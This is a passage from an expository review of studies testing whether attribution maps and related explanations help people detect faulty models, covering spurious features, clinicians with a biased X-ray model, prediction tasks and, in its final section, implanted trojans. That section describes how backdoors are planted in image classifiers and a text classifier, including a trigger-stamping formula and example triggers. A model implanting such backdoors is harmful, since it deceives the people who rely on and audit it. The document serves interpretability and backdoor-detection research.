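Each question showed photographs of four dog breeds, with the model's prediction and an attribution map for each. The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Participants rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason by choosing one of four prepared answers or writing their own. Each participant answered 21 questions, plus one repeated question to check that they were paying attention.

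All the models classified ten breeds of dog. The researchers trained the normal model on ordinary photographs. For the spurious model, they gave each breed its own background, such as a canyon for beagles, a blue sky for chihuahuas and snow for Great Pyrenees. The photographs shown to participants had the same backgrounds, so the spurious feature was visible. The study also covered other bugs, which mostly produced visibly wrong predictions.

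| Map | Sound model: median | Sound model: mean | Spurious model: median | Spurious model: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3.77 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2.81 | 3 | 3.05 |

With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, people's median rating was two points lower for the spurious model than for the sound one. Integrated Gradients produced no such drop, and the mean rating was slightly higher for the spurious model than for the sound one. The models were the same in each case, so the choice of attribution method affected people's ratings.

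Without a control condition, it is unclear whether some maps helped or others did harm. If people who saw no maps would have given both models a 4, then the gradient and SmoothGrad maps helped people spot the fault. But if the odd backgrounds alone would have led people to give the spurious model a 2, those maps added nothing and the Integrated Gradients maps hid the problem. This second possibility is a real concern because pasted backgrounds can look artificial. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, criticise an earlier data set of this type because its images make it easy for participants to suspect the background.

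The participants' reasons suggest that the maps had some effect. Most said that the spurious model's map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. Even so, their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method may reveal a spurious feature without leading people to a reliable decision. The claim in their abstract that participants failed to identify defective models using attributions is too strong for this part of the study, because the median rating was 2 with two of the three methods.

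### Warning people about spurious features

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues added a control condition and explicitly warned a randomly chosen group of participants, but not the rest, about possible spurious features. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. As before, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier.

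Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a ranking of training images or no explanation. The ranking came from influence functions, which estimate how much the model's error on a test image would change if a training image had more weight in training. If the top-ranked training images for a test image with a tag mostly have tags too, the model may be relying on the tag.

The median ratings were as follows.

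| Explanation | Blinded: sound model | Blinded: spurious model | Warned: sound model | Warned: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The blinded control participants gave both models a 4, so the predictions alone did not lead them to distrust the spurious model. Blinded participants with SmoothGrad maps gave it a 3, a statistically significant difference from the control condition. The effect was weak, because a 3 is the middle of the scale and does not amount to rejecting the model. Participants with influence functions also gave the spurious model a 3, but they gave the sound model the same rating, which looks more like general caution than detection of the fault.

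Warning people about the spurious feature did not improve the result for SmoothGrad. The medians were again 4 and 3, and this time the difference from the control condition was not significant for the spurious model. This is surprising because the paper's automated scores had suggested that maps can reveal a visible feature to someone who knows to look for it. Not knowing about the feature was probably not the only obstacle.

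Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that only the warned TCAV users rejected the spurious model, with a median rating of 2. But these users also rated the sound model lower than blinded TCAV users did, with a median of 3. The medians for the two models were one point apart in both TCAV groups and both SmoothGrad groups. On these medians, the warning made TCAV users stricter with both models but no better at telling them apart.

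Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse, so a one-point difference in the table could reflect a large shift in opinion or a very small one. For example, if 13 out of 25 people choose 4 and the other 12 choose 3, the median is 4, but it would drop to 3 if one person changed from 4 to 3.

In the 2020 study, participants who used SmoothGrad rated the models two points apart. The later study replaced the distinctive backgrounds with tags, stripes and blur, and it recruited more people with little knowledge of machine learning. Either change could explain the later study's smaller gap.

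### Asking what the model uses

How someone rates a model depends on both what they have noticed and how much they mind it. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that participants considered a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. A rating of 3 or 4 is therefore weak evidence that an explanation failed to reveal the fault. In the main study, the researchers asked participants directly which attributes the model used.

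The researchers tested two alternatives to attribution maps on computer-generated pictures of imaginary animals made of eight blocks. Peekies have a pair of legs drawn in towards the middle of the body, while Stretchies have them extended outwards. In some pictures the position of the legs is ambiguous, so the researchers made colour useful there by making Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue. They also gave most Stretchies rounder blocks, except where the legs were ambiguous. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

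They then measured what the trained network relied on by changing one attribute at a time. Moving the legs changed 41.7% of its predictions, changing the animal's colour 7.1% and changing the shape of the blocks 3.9%. Changing the background changed 2.6% of predictions, but in no consistent direction, so they counted the background as irrelevant.

The researchers recruited 240 people with academic degrees and kept the answers of 192 after removing those who had misunderstood the task or copied and pasted their answers. Each person saw 50 images in one of three forms:

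- **Predictions only.** A grid sorted the images into five columns, from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". This was the control condition.
- **Counterfactuals.** Each row showed an animal gradually changing in ways that altered the model's output.
- **Concepts.** Each row showed images that shared a pattern in the network's internal activity, with the corresponding regions highlighted.

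The counterfactuals were made with an invertible network, which can turn its internal features back into an image. The network converts an image x into features z = φ(x), and a linear classifier gives them the score wᵀz + b. Adding αw to the features changes the score by αwᵀw. Applying the inverse to the changed features produces the counterfactual image, φ⁻¹(z + αw), which has the new score.

Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. Guessing would give 50% correct answers.

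| Attribute and correct answer | Predictions only | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position: relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour: relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape: relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background: irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture: irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and predictions alone was not statistically significant. Without the control condition, the 84.5% result would have looked like a success for counterfactuals, even though people could do nearly as well with a well-organised set of predictions.

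The average does not show that counterfactuals helped with colour, the attribute that was hardest to find. They raised the share of people who recognised that colour mattered from 59.2% to 82.3%. But they also led more people to conclude wrongly that the background mattered, because the generated images changed it slightly. Twenty-one participants mentioned the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. The differences for colour and background were both statistically significant, although the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance.

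People did not always find the biases from predictions alone. In *Two4Two* (2021), an earlier pilot with the same type of imaginary animal, 30 people saw a simple display of example images. Only 43% identified a colour bias and 47% a rotation bias, so an explanation could still help.

Participants did worse than guessing with the concept explanations, so the explanations must have misled them. About 81% of those who saw them thought the background was relevant. Many expected the highlighting to cover a relevant feature completely and in every image. When the highlighting covered the whole animal, participants could not tell whether the model was using colour, shape or the position of the legs. Attribution maps also highlight places, so they have the same problem when two attributes occupy the same pixels. However, Sixt and colleagues did not test attribution maps, and the 32% result does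 not measure how well people would do with them.

Some participants also missed the colour bias because they expected it to hold without exception. One reasoned that colour could not matter, since both types of animal came in blue. Participants who thought in terms of probabilities handled such exceptions better.

### Clinicians and biased advice

A doctor using a model often has to decide whether to follow its advice about one patient. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues studied this decision in a randomised trial published in 2023. They used heat maps over chest X-rays as explanations, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused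 a patient's breathing to fail.

The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without AI. They then saw six patients along with a model's predictions, which came from a reasonably accurate model for three patients and a deliberately biased one for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with these predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. In one case, the researchers had trained the biased model to predict age and presented its output as the likelihood of pneumonia. This model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

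Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. Their accuracy changed as follows when they saw the models' predictions.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost with the biased model. This difference was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The trial therefore does not rule out some protective effect, but it gives good evidence that heat maps are not enough, because clinicians who saw them still did clearly worse than they had without AI.

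Unlike the husky study, the trial had a control condition and expert participants, but it tested more than whether people notice a strange map. A clinician who saw bones highlighted on an X-ray had to recognise that they were a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia, discount the model's prediction and reach the right diagnosis from the other evidence. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the map highlighted areas outside the lungs. The accuracy figures do not show how many clinicians noticed the problem but followed the model's prediction anyway.

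Maps may also add little when the model has no planted fault. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding maps was not statistically significant, and some of it could be due to practice, because the readings with maps came last.

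## User studies: predicting the model's answers and spotting its mistakes

Asking people to predict a model's output gives answers that are either right or wrong, whereas their ratings of the model depend partly on how strict they are. In the usual design, participants study examples with the model's outputs and maps, then predict its outputs for new inputs. If they learned something from the maps about how the model works, they should predict more accurately than people who studied the same examples without maps.

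The participants usually see no maps for the new inputs, because a map can give away the model's output. Suppose a useless attribution method coloured the left half of every picture the model called a wolf and the right half of every picture it called a husky. People who saw these maps would soon predict every output correctly without learning anything about what the model looks for. Hiding the maps also makes the test harder than some real uses of maps, since people must remember a pattern and find it in a new image without a map.

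People can also do well without learning anything from the examples. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, someone who names the animal in each photograph will predict 90% of its outputs. Researchers can prevent this by choosing images so that the classifier gets half of them wrong.

### Three tasks and six kinds of map

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran this kind of test on three tasks with 1,150 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. The first repeated the wolf and husky problem, with a classifier that relied on the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape, to see whether maps could teach people an unfamiliar strategy. The third used a standard image classifier that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes, to see whether maps could help people understand its failures. On the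 wolf and fox tasks, half of the classifiers' predictions were wrong.

About 240 people per task passed the attention checks. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. They could look back at the five examples, so the test did not depend much on memory.

Each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw maps with the examples, and each group's maps came from a different method: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, gradient × input, or occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls. The control group saw no maps. The last group saw uninformative maps, which highlighted whatever stood out in the picture and did not use the classifier. If people simply try harder when they have a map to look at, this group should also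 have improved.

Colin and colleagues call their measure Utility. After K examples, it is

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the classifier's output for a new image x, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of someone who studied K examples with maps, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is that of someone who studied the same examples without maps. A value above 1 means the maps helped. The calculation for Grad-CAM on the wolf and husky task is as follows.

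| Examples studied | Correct with Grad-CAM | Correct without maps | Utility-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 1.39 |
| 10 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 1.29 |
| 15 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 1.34 |

The overall Utility score is the average of the three values, 1.34. The scores for every method were:

| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
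| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Maps helped people predict the classifier's outputs for the wolves and huskies. People with Grad-CAM predicted 82% of outputs correctly on average, compared with 62% in the control condition. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also produced statistically significant gains. The uninformative maps did not help, so extra effort can't explain the improvement. The original husky study had no separate control group, so its evidence is weaker.

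The ranking of the methods changed with the task. The gradient was among the weakest methods on wolves and huskies but tied for best on leaves, where only the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no map. Colin and colleagues suggest that the ranking depends on the size of the feature. A snowy background is large, and a gradient map breaks it into speckles that are hard to interpret. The leaf classifier seemed to rely on veins or the edge of the leaf. Gradient maps can show these fine details, while Grad-CAM's coarse grid and occlusion's large patches blur them.

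The change was mostly that Grad-CAM lost its advantage over gradient maps. For wolves and huskies, people with Grad-CAM were 17 percentage points more accurate than people with gradient maps. For leaves, they were about two points less accurate, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of 30.

Utility scores are also hard to compare across tasks, because they depend on how well people do without maps. Participants in the control condition averaged 75% on the leaves, so even perfect predictions would have given a Utility of only 1.33, slightly below Grad-CAM's score for wolves and huskies.

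### Why no map helped with the foxes

None of the six methods significantly improved people's predictions on the fox task. Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons. They tested the first, poor faithfulness, by deleting the highest-scoring pixels, and found that the fox maps were not noticeably less faithful than the others. On the other two tasks, some of the methods with the best faithfulness scores helped people least. Two other faithfulness metrics did not predict usefulness any better.

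This is a good reason not to choose a map for people based on such metrics alone. It is weaker evidence that faithfulness itself doesn't matter, because deletion can measure faithfulness incorrectly, as the code example from He and colleagues showed. The comparison also rests on only six methods and two tasks where maps helped.

Another possibility was that the fox maps were too complicated. The researchers estimated each map's complexity from how well it compressed as a JPEG. Simpler maps were more useful for the wolf and husky images, but the results for the leaf images were inconclusive. The fox maps were also not significantly more complex than the others.

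The researchers favour a third explanation, that maps show which parts of an image influence a model but not what it detects there. This should be a bigger problem when the highlighted parts of the two classes look alike. Similarity scores for the highlighted patches were 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes and 0.24 to 0.31 for wolves and huskies, depending on the method. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps may stop being useful above some level of similarity. But the patches highlighted by Integrated Gradients on the leaves also scored 0.41, and those maps helped significantly, so similarity may contribute to the problem but can't fully explain why maps fail.

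*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that draws on this work, concludes that attribution methods are good enough to find biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

### Noticing features but missing errors

Maps can draw attention to the right features without making people much better at predicting the model's answers. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples, including some that the network had got wrong. Half of the participants also saw maps of the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a map of the photograph they were asked about.

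People with maps predicted 60.7% of the network's outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed features the network seemed to use, 84% of the features named by people with maps were things a map could point to, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% for people without maps. People without maps more often mentioned general properties such as colour or the background.

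Both groups were too optimistic about the network. On average, participants correctly predicted its output for 79% of the photographs in which it found an animal that was there, but only 47% of those in which it reported an animal that wasn't there and 37% of those in which it missed one. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%, better than either group's average. Participants couldn't have known this, but it shows how little of the network's behaviour they had learned to predict.

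Missed objects are a particular problem for attribution maps, which mostly highlight evidence for an output. If a network fails to detect a horse, there may be little to highlight.

The same problem appeared in a study of software that detects vehicles in driving scenes. In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 68 people to predict which vehicles the detector would find and which other objects it would mistake for vehicles. Participants also judged whether covering part of a detected vehicle would change the output. Participants then studied 32 scenes in which coloured boxes marked the detector's successes, misses and false alarms, and half of the participants also saw attribution maps. All participants then repeated the prediction tasks with new scenes.

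Both groups became better at predicting false alarms and the effects of covering part of a vehicle, but not at predicting which vehicles the detector would miss. The maps made no significant difference to any of these results, so seeing the detector's output seems to have been enough for the improvement. But some of the improvement may have come from practice, because every participant studied the detector's output between the two tests.

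The maps may have added so little because people were already looking at the parts of the scene that the detector relied on. Qi and colleagues turned participants' gaze into maps, tested them as if they were attributions, and found them about as faithful to the detector as the real attribution maps. In the wolf and husky photographs, by contrast, the model relied on the background, where people were not already looking.

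### Is this answer right?

In practice, people often see the model's answer and must decide whether to accept it. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 lay participants. Each saw an image, a classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, then said whether the label was correct. The maps stayed visible because participants were judging an answer they could already see.

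Half of the participants judged photographs from ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of object and animal, and the others judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. The researchers used equal numbers of images the classifier had labelled correctly, images it had mislabelled, and images they had altered slightly to make it fail.

The control group saw only the image, the label and the confidence. Two groups also saw attribution maps, from either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small region that best supports the label. Another group saw maps from a program that highlights the main object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training images with that label that were most similar to the image according to the classifier's internal features. The share of correct judgements was as follows:

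| What people saw besides the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Main object highlighted | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, neither attribution method was significantly better than highlighting the main object. Showing people the nearest training images worked best, and was significantly better than Grad-CAM. For example, when the classifier had mislabelled a bird, people could see that it looked different from other birds with that label.

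On dog breeds, people shown Extremal Perturbation maps or the nearest training images did significantly worse than people in the control condition. People shown Grad-CAM maps did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant. A map that highlights a dog's body doesn't help someone who doesn't know the breed, and three photographs of a nearly identical breed can make a wrong label look right. Two-thirds of the images had wrong labels, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group's average on the dogs.

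Maps look more helpful if we count only unaltered ImageNet photographs and weight each kind of case by how often it occurs. People given the label and confidence were then right 84.8% of the time, and maps raised this by about two to four points. But the maps that ignored the classifier also helped, so people may have benefited from being shown where the object was rather than from learning about the classifier.

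With the same weighting, a rule that accepted every dog label above a certain confidence was right 81.1% of the time. People shown confidence alone or any of the maps did worse than this rule, while people shown the nearest training images did slightly better, at 82.9%. Those images therefore helped with an ordinary mix of dog photographs but hurt when most of the labels were wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues also checked three common metrics that score a map higher when it highlights the object inside a box drawn by people. None had a correlation above 0.22 with how well people judged the labels. The results don't cover the gradient, Integrated Gradients or SHAP, which the researchers dropped after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy for participants to use.

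Eleven machine-learning researchers also did the ImageNet task. The six who saw nearest training images were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0%. The groups are too small to estimate the difference reliably, but there was no sign that expertise made Grad-CAM more useful.

### Replacing the person with an AI predictor

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers now ask an AI system to make the predictions instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses such a system to estimate how useful explanations are to people, because earlier work found that predictability correlates with people's ratings of explanations.

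*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested attributions for three language models that answered questions about short passages. The attribution method altered parts of the passage to find which ones mattered most to an answer. An AI predictor, rather than a person, then had to guess the model's answer to a different question about the same passage. Giving the predictor the highest-scoring sentence raised the share of its guesses that exactly matched the model's answer by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Giving it the highest-scoring word changed that share by about one point at most. Hong and Roth leave open how closely such results match human understanding.

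An AI predictor can also do well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four small language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had misclassified half of the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. On several data sets, predictors given only the task description and class names scored above 70%. They had no information about the classifier but tended to make some of the same mistakes. Explanations, including LIME attributions, did little to improve their scores.

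Replacing the class names with codes such as "Class_1" did not prevent leakage. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that only named the class behind each code, and it beat all the real explanations they compared it with. Hiding explanations during the test did not help, because the examples had already revealed what the codes meant.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) designed a harder test using unexpected behaviours that language models show in ordinary use. They collected 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly taken from real conversations. An AI investigator looked for odd behaviour, edited the prompt and collected new responses to see which edits changed the behaviour.

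In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the numbers returned by a short piece of code. Its answer for `randomNum(10, 2)` was 2 to 9, but the correct range was 2 to 11. The error was caused by the misleading names of the code's two inputs, "max" and "min". The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

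The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They kept as true claims those where the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 points, and as false claims those where it had changed it by 15 or less. An AI predictor read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text:

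- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, each with a short label.

None of the tools could edit the prompt or change the activations, since that would amount to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. The AUROC scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B were:

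| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools significantly lowered Gemini's. The tools did not help with a second, smaller model either, or when the researchers allowed more calls and tried to improve the instructions.

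Each tool changed Claude's answer on 8% to 16% of the claims, usually towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, this shift raised accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowered it on true claims from 73% to 63%. The autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked the two. In a sample of 479 true claims, only three had a description in which one caused the other.

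The autoencoder's descriptions could also mislead the predictor. When a user asked about the goals that streamers set, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

Every predictor was an AI system, so these results do not measure how useful the tools would be to people. A person might predict less well from the conversation alone and so have more to gain from the tools, or might be misled even more by the descriptions. The results also do not apply directly to attribution maps. The three tools describe what is active inside the model, while an attribution scores how much each part of the prompt mattered to the output, which is closer to what the predictors needed to know. Karvonen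 and colleagues did not test whether attributions would have helped.

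## Finding implanted trojans and other hidden behaviours

A model with a trojan can do well on ordinary tests because they don't contain the trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, implanted trojans in an image classifier, which lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 2.9 percentage points. But when they pasted one trigger, a smiley emoji, onto a photograph, the classifier labelled it a bullfrog 96% of the time. Some natural faults also appear only when a model receives an unfamiliar input, but trojans are easier to use in a test because the researchers chose the trigger and know the right answer.

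The missing trigger is also a problem for attribution. A map scores the parts of an input, so it can highlight the emoji only in a picture that contains one. Someone who has noticed a strange output and kept the input can use a map to look for the cause, but maps of ordinary photographs can't show the trigger.

### When the trigger is already in the picture

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested attribution methods on pictures that contained the trigger. To implant a trojan, they stamped a pattern on some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a target class. If Δ is the pattern and M is a mask that equals 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, the stamped version of image x is

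x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · Δ

The mask then shows which pixels a map should highlight.

The researchers made 36 trojaned models from three standard image classifiers. Half of the models had one trigger, a grey square in one of three sizes. The other half had eight triggers each, which differed in texture, colour or shape, and each trigger made the model predict a different class. For some models the triggers were always in the bottom right corner of the image, and for others they were in random places.

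Lin and colleagues compared seven attribution methods on 100 test images. Five of them were the gradient, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME and occlusion. The other two were Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation, and feature ablation, which alters groups of pixels and records how the output changes. They drew a box around the most highlighted region of each map and scored it in three ways:

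- **Overlap:** the intersection over union of the box and the trigger.
- **Recovery rate:** the share of images that the model classifies correctly after the researchers replace everything inside the box with the original photograph.
- **Recovery difference:** roughly the share of pixels that still differ from the original photograph after this replacement. A low score is good.

Averaged over the 18 models with eight triggers, the first two scores were:

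| Method | Overlap | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 66% |
| Occlusion | 0.51 | 87% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.48 | 63% |
| Feature ablation | 0.44 | 82% |
| Gradient | 0.42 | 78% |
| LIME | 0.34 | 97% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.29 | 68% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME can uncover the whole trigger. LIME had the highest recovery rate, but its overlap was the second lowest, probably because many of its boxes were too large. On one model it had a recovery rate of 100% and an overlap of only 0.18, so a box containing the whole trigger would have been five or six times the trigger's size. Neither the recovery rate nor the recovery difference penalises oversized boxes. A box around the entire picture would restore the original photograph and get the best possible score on both.

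A low recovery rate can also be misleading. In one example the box covered nearly all of the trigger, but the few trigger pixels left outside it still made the model give the wrong label. LIME therefore suits someone who wants to remove a trigger and doesn't mind losing some of the picture around it. Guided Grad-CAM and occlusion were better at showing where the trigger was.

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) object that Lin and colleagues did not guarantee that the trigger alone caused the changed prediction. In their own benchmark, they restore a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones. When that share equals the size of the trigger, a method gains nothing by highlighting too much. They also include triggers that people cannot see, which suit automatic scoring but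 not user studies, because a person would find nothing unusual in the highlighted area.

Attribution can also pick out a trigger in text. In an example from *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), the meaningless word "tq" in a film review received a far higher attribution score than the ordinary words around it. A reader might have spotted "tq" without any scores, so the example is weak evidence that attribution helps people find triggers made of ordinary words.

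Software can also search attributions for anomalies without showing anyone a map. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one such method, which separated trojaned detectors of malicious PDF files from clean ones with an AUROC of up to 0.99. According to the report, the approach may not work for tasks such as detecting objects in images, where triggers usually leave no clear anomaly in the attributions.

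### Sixteen methods and an edge detector

An attribution map may highlight a smiley emoji only because the emoji stands out, as with the watermark in Clark and colleagues' experiment. Casper and colleagues checked for this by comparing attribution methods with an edge detector. They applied 16 methods from a standard software library to two trojaned networks. The triggers were small pictures, such as the emoji or a clownfish, covering about 8% of the image. For 100 images with a trigger, they measured the correlation between each map and a mask of the trigger.

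Casper and colleagues found that only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including the gradient and LIME, did slightly better than the edge detector on average. The remaining ten, including Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and KernelSHAP, did not. A smiley has many edges, so an edge detector can partly match the mask without any information about the trojan. A score no higher than the edge detector's is therefore not evidence that a method's maps reflect what the network learned.

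Correlation with the whole trigger is a demanding measure, though, because the network might recognise the emoji by its eyes alone. If a map marks a tenth of the trigger's pixels and nothing else, every pixel it marks is correct, but its correlation with the mask is only about 0.3. The measure favours methods that highlight broad, even areas, such as occlusion, over methods that highlight scattered points. But a person looking at those points would still be looking at the emoji. The test shows that most maps match the trigger's outline poorly, but it doesn't show whether they would lead a person to the trigger.

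### Asking people to name the trigger

Casper and colleagues also tested 1,000 people. The participants saw images made by feature synthesis, which works backwards from an output. None of them saw a saliency map, so the two experiments together don't show that people failed to find trojans with saliency maps.

To find out what makes a network answer "bullfrog", a typical synthesis method starts with a random patch and changes it in small steps that raise the bullfrog score. If a trojan links bullfrogs to smileys, the finished patch may look like a smiley. Synthesis has a major advantage over attribution because it requires no picture of the trigger. The researchers tested seven existing methods and two new ones. Synthetic patches are often hard to describe, so one of the new methods, SNAFUE, searches about 265,000 natural images for those that affect the network in much the same way.

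The network had 12 trojans of three types.

| Type | Trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the image | Smiley → bullfrog | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole image redrawn in a certain style | Jellybeans → ruler | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object that is really in the photograph | Fork → cicada | 31–43% |

A separate group of 100 people tested each of the nine methods. For every trojan, they saw ten synthesised images and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A tenth group saw the images from all the methods.

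No single method helped people choose correctly more than half of the time on average. The four best methods were SNAFUE, two that adjust an image generator until its patches fool the network, and one that synthesises an image of the target class. People who saw images from all nine methods did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin. No method was generally successful with the style triggers.

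The multiple-choice format may make weak methods look better than they are. Casper and colleagues suspect that some images were essentially noise that happened to resemble the right option more than the wrong ones. A real investigator would not have a list of eight possible triggers to choose from.

The researchers conclude that synthesis achieves more than attribution while requiring less. It does require less, but the study can't show which is more useful to people, because the researchers scored the maps by correlation and the synthesised images by people's answers. Someone who saw an occlusion map of a photograph containing a smiley might well name the smiley, but they might also name it without the map, so a fair comparison would need a control condition without maps.

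A later competition invited researchers to beat the previous best result of 49%. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry set a new record using an improved image generator. Entrants could also try to identify four secret triggers by any method. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and two of the five entries named all four.

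One of those two entries, TextCAVs, adapts TCAV so that the user can test a concept by typing a word instead of collecting example images. It listed the words that affected the trojaned network more than a trojan-free network trained to recognise the same classes. The other entry also compared the trojaned network with a trojan-free one. Someone investigating a model from an unknown source may not have a trojan-free version of it.

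Together, the 2023 study and the competition produced methods that helped people identify every patch and natural-feature trigger, but not the style triggers. Attribution maps would also have trouble with style triggers, because the maps highlight particular locations and a style covers the whole picture.

### Are trojans too easy?

Implanting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association between the trigger and the output. Casper and colleagues warn that finding trojans may therefore be much easier than finding real bugs. The emoji trigger overrides nearly everything else in the photograph, while a natural spurious feature often influences the output alongside better evidence. For example, the networks that Clark and colleagues trained on watermarked photographs still relied largely on the animals. A method that finds the emoji might miss a weaker clue such as the watermark. The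 poor results for attribution maps are also more worrying because the effect they had to detect was strong.

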